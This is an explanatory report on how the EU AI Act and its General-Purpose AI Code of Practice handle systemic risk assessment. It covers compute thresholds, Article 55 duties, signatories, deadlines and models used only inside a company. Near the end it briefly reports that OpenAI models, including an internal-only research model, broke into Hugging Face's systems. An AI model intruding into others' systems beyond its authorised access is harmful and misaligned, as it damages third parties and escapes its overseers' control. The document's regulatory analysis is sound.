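# Systemic risk assessment under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

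## What does the AI Act require of the most advanced models, and what does the Code add?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook meant to help companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union comply with the AI Act, the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published it on 10 July 2025. One of its three chapters, Safety and Security, covers systemic risk, which is roughly the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could do, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. The Act requires the companies behind these models to assess and mitigate this risk but gives very little detail on how to do so. The Safety and Security chapter provides that detail in ten commitments.

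Most of the AI Act concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, and the rules depend on how risky the product's use is. Large language models fit this scheme badly because the same model can power both a homework helper and a hacking tool. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk alone. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) added a chapter on general-purpose models. This became Chapter V, Articles 51 to 56.

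The main dates:

- **1 August 2024:** the AI Act enters into force.
- **10 July 2025:** the Commission publishes the Code.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties for general-purpose models start to apply, but the Commission cannot yet fine their providers.
- **2 August 2026:** the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, starts to enforce the duties, as the Commission announced in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

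The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces this definition from Article 3. The rules apply regardless of the provider's home country, so they cover OpenAI in San Francisco as well as Mistral in Paris.

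### Which models count as having systemic risk

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products (quoted from the online copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation). The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before release. It gives no numerical threshold, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the threshold at 10^23 floating-point operations (elementary calculations, such as multiplying two numbers) of training compute.

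Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk narrowly. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model. A chatbot that gives millions of travellers the wrong train times does not pose a systemic risk, because a much weaker model would make the same mistakes and the risk is therefore not specific to high-impact capabilities.

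*Article 51*, in the European Commission's official online text, sets out two ways a model can enter the category. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" are supposed to establish. It also qualifies if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

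Because measuring capabilities is slow and leaves room for argument, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used a total of more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This is a hundred times CSET's threshold for general-purpose models. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters would cross the Article 51(2) threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and a model below the threshold can still qualify on its capabilities. In July 2025 CSET counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in the category.

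As the frontier advances, a fixed compute threshold covers more models that are behind it, which worried the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. If so, companies with models well behind the frontier would owe duties meant for the frontier, even though systemic risk is by definition specific to frontier capabilities. The chairs suggested a higher threshold, a quick procedure for contesting the presumption, thresholds based on something other than compute, or a public statement of enforcement priorities.

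The threshold was unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross it in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" through a delegated act (a secondary law that the Commission adopts and that Parliament or the Council can block), but sets no date. Lexis+ (2026) notes that the Commission may decide the timing when the underlying law sets no date.

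*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually known as the AI Omnibus, amended dozens of the AI Act's provisions in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change Articles 51 to 55. The National Law Review also lists the general-purpose rules, including the systemic risk duties, among those that still apply on the original timetable.

### What Article 55 demands

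Once a model is in the category, Article 55(1) adds four duties to the documentation and copyright duties that every general-purpose provider has. The provider must:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and in particular carry out and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
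- (c) track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, along with possible corrective measures;
- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 3(49) separately defines "serious incident" to cover deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

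The Act contains little else on method. CSET described it as "relatively vague" about implementation, which seems fair and, if anything, mild. Point (b) requires providers to assess systemic risks but does not specify which risks, how much testing is enough, how much remaining risk is tolerable, or who in the company should decide. Point (a) mentions standardised protocols, but according to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not yet requested a European standard for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

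There is a decent case for leaving the detail out of the Act, since a regulation takes years to change and a test that was informative about a model in 2024 may be useless for one in 2026. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes of practice, which are easier to revise and spell out how providers can meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55. The Commission then assesses whether a code covers those duties.

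Article 56(6) is the only provision in Chapter V that the Omnibus changed. The original allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a formal legal measure. The new version removes that power, and the Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to Recital 41 of the amending regulation, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect".

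### Three chapters, ten commitments

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has three chapters. The Transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter sets out how to build a policy that complies with EU copyright law. Both help providers comply with Article 53 and are open to every provider of a general-purpose model. Only the Safety and Security chapter concerns systemic risk. It helps providers comply with Article 55, and the Commission expects it to be relevant to a small number of them. Its ten commitments bind the signatories, the providers that have signed the Code or this chapter.

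| Commitment | What the signatory does |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Writes, applies and updates a standing document on how it manages systemic risk |
| 2. Systemic risk identification | Works out which systemic risks the model poses and describes how each could happen |
| 3. Systemic risk analysis | Studies each risk through model evaluations, outside information, risk modelling and monitoring after release |
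| 4. Systemic risk acceptance determination | Sets criteria for acceptable risk and goes ahead only if the model meets them |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Makes the model safer, for example by filtering its training data or limiting access |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protects the model from theft, leaks and unauthorised access |
| 7. Safety and Security Model Reports | Reports to the AI Office on the model's risks and the reasons for releasing it |
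| 8. Systemic risk responsibility allocation | Settles who in the company answers for systemic risk and gives them adequate resources |
| 9. Serious incident reporting | Tracks serious incidents and reports them to the authorities |
| 10. Additional documentation | Keeps records for the AI Office and publishes summaries where necessary |

Article 55's cybersecurity duty became Commitment 6 of the Code, and its incident duty became Commitment 9. Its duty to "assess and mitigate" risks expanded into Commitments 2 to 5, with model evaluation as one part of Commitment 3. The official text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), cites Article 55(1) as the legal basis for both identifying and analysing risk. It also specifies some of the risks that every signatory has to cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear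 weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

Commitment 4 is arguably the Code's biggest addition. Article 55(1) of the Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but contains no rule for deciding when a model is too risky to release. The Code requires signatories to write such a rule and follow it.

Commitment 8 covers how the company is organised, which the four duties do not mention. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides it into four responsibilities that a provider must assign: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and giving assurance that the arrangement works. The Commission published this full report on a single commitment fifteen months after the Code, which suggests that the Code, although detailed, needs further explanation.

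### The Framework and the Model Report

Much of the work under the chapter ends up in one of two documents, and their names are easy to mix up.

Each provider has one Framework, a standing policy that covers all its models, including those still in development. It contains the criteria for acceptable risk, mostly in the form of systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels that the provider defines mainly by what a model can do. For each tier, the provider outlines the safeguards a model would need. The provider also estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The rest of the Framework covers when during development the provider will run quick tests, who is responsible for what, and whether outsiders such as governments have any influence on release decisions.

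In the Model Report, the provider argues that a particular model satisfies the rules in its Framework. A report normally covers one model, but it may cover several if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others. It describes the model, the results of its evaluations and the safeguards in place. Its core is a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, together with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

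CSET sees a safeguard in having the provider set its tiers beforehand, because it then cannot adjust its tolerance for risk when a launch is near. This is only partly right, because the chapter also lets a provider revise its Framework. The revised version must still be state of the art, but no clause expressly forbids loosening a tier shortly before a release. Doing so quietly would be hard, though, because each update needs a changelog that explains how and why the Framework changed, and the AI Office receives the unredacted version within days.

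### Identify, analyse, decide, mitigate, repeat

The two documents record a process that the Code terms the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process, or full assessment for short. It has four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks that stem from the model.
2. Analyse each of them, which includes testing the model and estimating how probable and how severe the harm would be.
3. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The provider applies the criteria from its Framework and adds a safety margin for what it may have got wrong.
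4. If the answer is no, add safety or security mitigations and go back to step 1.

Suppose a provider's Framework has a cyber offence tier for models that can break into well-defended networks without expert help, and tests show that a new model can do so. The Framework's mitigations for that tier are filters that block requests for help with attacks, and access limited to vetted users. The provider puts both in place and then repeats the risk assessment, which now includes checking whether people can get around the filters.

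Going back to identification makes sense even when only the safeguards have changed, because safeguards have side effects. The chapter gives the example of training a model on samples of bad behaviour, which can make later bad behaviour harder to spot. To limit repetition, the provider can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

The loop ends when the provider finds that the risks are acceptable. Without that finding, the provider may not proceed and, depending on the case, must hold the model back, restrict access to it, or withdraw it from the market. However, the provider makes the finding itself, using criteria it sets.

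A provider must complete the full assessment at least once before it places a model on the EU market, and again if it has reason to think that its justification no longer holds, for example because the model has gained access to new tools. Between full assessments, it runs lighter-touch evaluations, often automated, and monitors how the model behaves in use. If these reveal a concern, the provider must investigate further or repeat the four steps.

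## What does signing the Code change, and which companies have signed?

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the four duties in Article 55(1) apply to every provider of a model with systemic risk. Signing changes how a provider proves that it meets those duties, and probably how many questions it gets from the AI Office.

In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, Article 55(2) allows three kinds of proof.

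- The provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but only until a harmonised standard comes out.
- The provider may comply with a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. It then has a "presumption of conformity" for whichever duties the standard covers.
- A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

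The second route is closed for now, because nobody has written a harmonised standard for these duties.

### Does the Code give a presumption of conformity?

Several papers on the AI Act credit the Code with a presumption of conformity. RPC's *Navigating the AI Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing, goes further and tells readers that providers who sign the Code and comply with it "will be deemed to comply" with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. (A presumption can at least be rebutted.)

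Signing the Code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity. Article 55(2) attaches that presumption to harmonised standards and only lets providers "rely on" codes. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which PYMNTS quoted at the time, expressly rule out a presumption for signatories. The Code itself states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* warned for that reason that the Code does not provide legal certainty. Recital 41 of the Omnibus settled any remaining doubt in July 2026 by stating that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity" (Council of the EU, 2026).

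Under a harmonised standard, a provider would show that it meets the standard, and the Commission would then have to prove that the provider had nevertheless broken the Act. Under the Code, a provider's work is evidence that the Commission can weigh. In principle, the Commission could accept that a company had followed every measure and still find a breach of Article 55. Such a finding would be awkward, since the Commission has itself found that the Code covers Article 55, and it seems unlikely where a measure is specific. It is easier to imagine where the Code leaves the substance to the provider, as it does with the criteria for acceptable risk. A company could write criteria, apply them faithfully, and still face the argument that they were too loose to "assess and mitigate" systemic risk.

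### The adequacy assessment and the approval that never came

The Commission found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties started to apply. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission's opinion confirmed that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, and that the Code remained non-binding. The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, separately assessed the Code and also found it adequate.

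When the Commission assessed the Code's adequacy, it asked whether a provider that followed the Code would meet its duties under the Act. It did not examine whether any particular company was following it. The Commission was not a disinterested judge, because its own AI Office had organised the drafting, so the Board's assessment was a useful check. The Omnibus has weakened that check for any future code. Under the old Article 56(6), the AI Office and the Board assessed adequacy together. Now the Commission assesses it, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

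Article 56(9) of the AI Act allows the Commission to set common rules through an implementing act if a code misses the August 2025 deadline or the AI Office finds it inadequate. Those rules would bind every provider. The AI Office did not find the Code inadequate.

The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a different implementing act, which could have given the Code "general validity within the Union" after a vote by a committee of member states. The Act never defined general validity. The most natural reading is that a formal legal decision would have replaced the published opinion, so the Code's standing as a route to compliance would no longer have rested on the Commission's view alone. Approval would not have forced anyone to sign, because Article 55(2) would still have allowed alternative means of compliance, and it would not have created a presumption of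 conformity. The Commission seems never to have used the power, since its page on the Code mentions the adequacy finding but no such act.

Article 55(2) still requires alternative means of compliance from providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, but there is no longer a procedure for approving one. Read literally, the article would put Anthropic and Google in the same position as companies that never signed. Recital 41 addresses this by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital cites Article 54(2) but presumably means 55(2), since 54(2) concerns the EU representatives of foreign providers. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law and do not create rights, but a court seems unlikely to prefer the literal reading.

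### What a signature is worth when the Commission sets a fine

The limit on fines is the same whether or not a provider signs the Code. Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's official online text, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

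The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, failed to answer a request for information properly, ignored a measure the Commission had requested, or refused access to a model for evaluation. Breaking the Code is not itself a ground for a fine, so a signatory that skips one of the Code's measures could avoid a fine if it met the underlying duty in another way, although it would have to explain how.

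Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments under the Code when it sets the amount of a fine, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower it, or by how much. PYMNTS quotes the guidelines as allowing the AI Office to take such commitments into account "favourably". *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) likewise reported that signatories could expect smaller fines and less scrutiny. This is plausible for a company that tried to follow the Code and fell short. But if a company signed the Code and then ignored it, the Commission might well treat its commitments as evidence that it knew what it should have been doing.

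The more immediate benefit of signing is in supervision. In its *General FAQ* (2025), the European Commission commits to focusing enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, which gives them a fairly clear idea of what the AI Office will ask. It also promised to treat signatories that did not implement everything at once as acting in good faith. Signatories sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, on applying the Code coherently, so they have some influence over how the AI Office reads the Code's vaguer passages.

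### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's list had 21 signatories of the full Code. Four are large, long-established technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon and IBM. Five are known mainly for their language models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. The other twelve are ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Almawave, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

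The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies assess systemic risk, because companies without a systemic-risk model can also sign the Code, including its Safety and Security chapter. It is more useful to check whether companies that develop such models have signed. In July 2025, CSET gave four examples of these models, developed by OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, and all four companies have signed the chapter.

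The list has also become shorter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories. There are now 22, including xAI. Accexible is one of the companies no longer listed, though it was still there in April 2026. The Commission gives no reasons on the page, and a signatory may withdraw at any time.

### Who has not, and why

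Meta is the best-known company that refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and included measures that went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. He added that this overreach would hold back the development and use of frontier models in Europe, as well as European companies that wanted to build on them.

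The second objection has some merit, because the Code's commitments on acceptable risk and on responsibility within the company have no direct counterpart in Article 55. One reply is that a company cannot "assess and mitigate" a risk without some idea of how much of it is tolerable. Another is that a voluntary code may ask for more than the law does, but this reply is weaker because the Code plays some part in how the AI Office treats companies that don't sign.

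According to the Commission's FAQ, a provider that doesn't sign the Code must report the measures it has taken and is expected to explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works. So Meta may be measured against the Code even though it refused to sign. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" seems too strong, since the FAQ contains no threat beyond supervision that the Act already allows, but companies do have an incentive to sign, and the Commission clearly intends it.

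Kaplan's argument about legal uncertainty is weaker. The Code leaves some questions open, but a company that refuses to sign it works from Article 55, which is much vaguer.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. These include Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was released in July 2024 and trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold in Article 51(2). Meta has to comply for any newer model with systemic risk as soon as the model reaches the EU market.

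xAI split the Code in two. In a statement that appears in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the company allowed that part of the Code promotes AI safety, but described other parts as "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions as overreach. The Commission replied on its signatories page that xAI will have to show compliance with the transparency and copyright duties by alternative adequate means. For systemic risk, though, xAI is in the same position as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google had complaints too, and warned about unintended consequences of the Act, but signed all three chapters.

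Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories. The Act applies to them, as it does to Meta, if they place models on the EU market. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone can then download and run) does not exempt them from Article 55, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk. Some Chinese models may have been too small to count as models with systemic risk. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. As training runs grow, fewer models will fall below it.

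### The same model, with and without a signature

Suppose two companies each train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and release it in the EU in late 2026, but only one has signed the Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* and its FAQ indicate what each company has to hand over.

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Notifies the AI Office of the model | Yes | Yes |
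| Main documents | Framework and Model Report | Report on how it intends to comply, with the measures it has taken |
| What it has to show | That it did what the Code requires | That its own method meets Article 55(1) |
| Likely follow-up | Questions about adherence to the Code | More requests for information and model access, including details of later changes to the model |
| Reports serious incidents | Yes | Yes |
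| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same |

A signatory gives the AI Office its Framework and its Model Report, and the AI Office can check both against the Code. For example, the Framework has a tier for the risk that the model helps people break into computer networks.

The non-signatory might reject tiers altogether and instead estimate the yearly damage that attackers would do with the model's help, releasing the model if the estimate stays under some limit. Article 55(1) does not forbid this, but the company loses any assurance that the AI Office will accept its method. It has to defend the method as well as the result, explaining why expected damage is the right measure, where the limit comes from, and how it handles the uncertainty for which the Code would require a safety margin. If it follows the Commission's suggestion of a gap analysis, it also has to go through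 the Code's measures one by one and explain why it left some out.

The duty to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance is binding under Article 55(2), but the gap analysis is only an example in the FAQ of how to do so. A company could presumably follow the whole Code without signing and submit a gap analysis that shows no gaps. It would then do all of a signatory's work without the benefit of the Commission's promise to focus on adherence to the Code, which makes sense only if the company objects to the act of signing.

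Extra requests also increase a company's risk of being fined, even if its risk assessment is sound. Giving a misleading answer to a formal request for information is a separate ground for a fine, and so is refusing access to the model.

### Are signatories more open about their models?

The only comparison of signatories and non-signatories covers documentation, not systemic risk. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, built at Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing company. Part of the benchmark scores how well providers publicly document their models. It covers 39 models from 13 providers and uses 21 questions, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points, for a maximum of 42. Most of the questions come from the documentation form in the Code's Transparency chapter.

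Eighteen of the models came from four signatories: Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. They averaged 27.6 points, against 26.3 for the other 21 models. This small lead comes entirely from one of the 21 questions, which gives 2 points if the provider has signed the Code. Without that question, the signatories average 25.6 out of 40 and the non-signatories still average 26.3.

Signatories' models scored higher than the rest on some topics and lower on others. They got 63.0% of the available points for describing intended and acceptable uses, compared with 46.8% for non-signatories' models. They got 45.1% compared with 51.2% on training data, and 5.6% compared with 16.7% on computing power and energy. Dalerci and colleagues attribute these differences largely to the kinds of organisation in each group. Commercial providers that sell access to their models need usage policies, while the non-signatories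 include more research groups that publish their models' weights and tend to document how they built them. Apertus 70B, from the non-signatory Swiss AI, got the top score of 38.

Dalerci and colleagues conclude that signing "does not result in greater transparency" about training data or computing costs, but their data do not really support a conclusion either way. Many of the models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, were released in 2024, before companies could sign the Code, and four companies are too few for a reliable average. The team also looked only at public documents, whereas the Transparency chapter is largely about information that a provider keeps ready for the AI Office and for companies that build on its model, so a signatory could fill in the chapter's whole form without gaining any points in the study.

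The comparison is even less informative about the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the 39 models are far too small to pose systemic risk as the Act defines it, and none of the questions covers how a provider tested for dangerous capabilities or decided that a release was acceptable. The comparison does show that a buyer should not assume that a signatory has good public documentation.

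## When must a provider assess a model?

Under Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory runs quick tests throughout a model's life and the full four-step assessment at a few key points. The signatory largely chooses when to run the quick tests, but it must finish the first full assessment before placing the model on the EU market.

### Quick tests at points the provider chooses

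Lighter-touch evaluations continue throughout the model's lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives a model its general abilities, and includes everything the provider later does to the model. Testing can therefore start months before there is a product.

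The provider picks the trigger points for these tests. Measure 1.2 suggests six ways to define them, listed here with an invented example of each:

- **time:** every four weeks;
- **training compute:** each time the total doubles;
- **development stage:** at the end of pre-training;
- **user access:** before staff outside the research team can use the model;
- **inference compute** (the computing power a model uses to produce its answers): before the provider lets the model reason ten times as long;
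- **affordances** (the tools and permissions a model has): before the model can run code.

These tests don't have to meet the standards of rigour for evaluations in a full assessment. They are meant to catch warning signs that need a closer look.

The Code sets no minimum number of trigger points and no maximum interval between them. A provider that tested twice in a year-long training run would not obviously be in breach. The provider must, however, describe and justify its trigger points in its Framework, so the AI Office can ask why it tests so rarely. Leaving the interval open makes sense because the right interval depends on how fast a model is improving, but it only works if the AI Office reads the justification critically.

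### When the full assessment is due

After release, the provider must repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". Measure 7.6 gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions under which the provider had said its justification would no longer hold has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
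3. The model's use, or the way companies build it into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so.
4. The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
5. The earlier assessment now looks materially inaccurate, or evaluation methods have improved materially.

The last two grounds can oblige a provider to reassess a model it hasn't changed. For example, a researcher might publish a prompting technique in October that doubles the model's score on the hacking tests the provider ran in May, which would show that the May results understated what the model could do. CSET describes the full assessment as something providers do before major deployment decisions, such as a release or a significant update, but that description is too narrow because it leaves out such cases.

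Kwon and Casper (2026) object in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the provider itself judges which changes are material, so many small changes could add up without triggering a reassessment. For example, if a model's test score rises by 1% a week, it will be about 35% higher after 30 weeks, even though no single week's gain looks important.

Every six months, providers must update the Model Reports of their most capable models on the market, and each update requires a full assessment. A provider can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances "have not changed". The Code omits "materially" here, so a series of small improvements would rule out this exception. But the six-monthly duty does not cover models that aren't on the market, which are Kwon and Casper's main concern.

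### The deadlines, with an invented example

The first deadline below comes from Article 52(1) of the AI Act and applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk. The others come from the Code and apply to its signatories. The last column applies the deadlines to an invented company that notifies the Commission of a new model on 2 February 2027 and releases it on 1 June 2027.

| What the provider must do | Deadline | Example |
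|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of the model | Without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the compute threshold or the provider learning that it will | 2 February 2027 |
| Confirm the Framework | Four weeks after notification and two weeks before release, whichever is earlier | 2 March 2027 |
| Give the AI Office the unredacted Framework | Five business days after confirming it | 9 March 2027 |
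| Finish the full assessment | Before release | Before 1 June 2027 |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | 1 June or 22 June 2027 |
| Update the report, if the model is among the provider's most capable on the market | At least every six months | 1 December 2027 |
| Assess the Framework | At least every 12 months from release | 1 June 2028 |

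Because companies plan their computing power in advance, the European Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's training compute before pre-training starts, and to notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds 10^25 operations. If the company in the example finished its estimate on 19 January, it had until 2 February to do so. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute in case the model exceeds the threshold later.

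Early notification also brings forward the deadline for the Framework. Two weeks before release would be 18 May, but the four-week limit expires on 2 March, so the company has to approve its criteria for acceptable risk three months before release. The two-week limit matters when notification comes late. A company that notified the Commission three weeks before release would have one week to confirm its Framework. A Framework is confirmed once it has received the approvals that the company's own governance rules require. A provider that already has a Framework would presumably only need to update it.

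The company may deliver its Model Report late only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report covers the reasons for the release and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. In the example, the AI Office might not receive the detailed test results until 22 June, three weeks after customers began using the model. The company must still finish the assessment before 1 June, because the extra time applies only to reporting.

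The six-monthly update has three exceptions. The provider can skip it if:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report or update;
- the provider will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer than an accepted reference model for every systemic risk identified.

If the company planned to release a more capable model on 15 December, it could skip the update due on 1 December. The Code doesn't specify when the six months start. Counting from release gives 1 December, whereas counting from a delayed full report would give 22 December.

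The Framework assessment covers the company's policy, not a particular model. The company examines whether its processes suit the models it has and those it expects over the next 12 months, and whether it has followed its own rules. If it has broken them and might do so again, it must draw up a plan to fix the problem. The company must do the assessment before the 12 months are up if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework, or the company's adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined, for example because a serious incident suggests that a model's risks are not acceptable.

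Providers submit the notification, the Framework and the Model Report through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission.

The deadline is weakest when outside events undermine an assessment. The provider must then update its Model Report within "a reasonable amount of time" and send the update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. Because the provider controls when it confirms the update, the AI Office could wait a long time for a revised report if a model already in use turns out to be more dangerous than expected. In the meantime, the provider would still have to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary under Measure 4.2.

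### A change made after release

The Code is clearest about deliberate changes. If a change to a model triggers a report update, the provider must finish both the full assessment and the update before offering the changed version on the market. Suppose the company in the example wants to let its model control a web browser from 1 September 2027, and this materially increases what the model can do. The company must then finish both by 31 August. However, the provider judges whether the change is material, so it has some room to argue that no assessment is needed.

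Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which would be 10^25 operations for a model trained with 3 × 10^25. If the original model had systemic risk, the new provider must notify the Commission and assess the modified model. Few modifications are that large today, so the original provider usually remains responsible for assessing systemic risk.

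### A staged or restricted release

If a company opens a model to twenty vetted customers in the EU a few months before releasing it to the public, the full assessment is due before the first of those customers gets access. Supplying the model to them already counts as placing it on the market. Article 3 of the Act refers to the first supply of a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, and sets no minimum number of users. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure. The Code lists staged access among its safety mitigations, but nothing in it suggests that a provider can use staged access to postpone the assessment.

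The second stage is less clear, because user access is one of the suggested triggers for a quick test, but no rule requires a full assessment each time the provider admits more people. Whether one is needed depends largely on why the provider originally accepted the risk. If it accepted the cyber risk because only vetted security firms could use the model, opening the model to the public removes that reason, and Measure 7.6 calls for a new full assessment. If the first assessment already assumed public access, a quick test may be enough.

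Even when a new assessment is needed, the Code does not clearly require the provider to finish it before giving the public access. Measure 7.6 requires the assessment to come first for a deliberate change "to a model", and wider access arguably changes only who can use the model. But a provider would break Measure 4.2 if it widened access when it could foresee unacceptable risk, so leaving the assessment until afterwards would be hard to defend.

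Offering a preview of a model only to American customers does not place it on the EU market. The model is placed on that market if one of those customers builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. The European Commission would then treat the original developer as the provider, unless the developer had clearly ruled out use of the model in the EU.

### A model used only inside the company

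In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's technical report attributed the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model", according to Andrš (2026). In the Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house fall outside the AI Act.

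Models used only inside a company can be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use versions trained to comply with any request, and may let them read private code or launch training runs.

When a provider assesses a released model, it clearly has to consider internal versions too, such as an unrestricted version kept for its researchers. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. Under the Code's glossary, references to the risks from a "model" also include the risks from its most advanced versions, and from those same versions with few or no safeguards.

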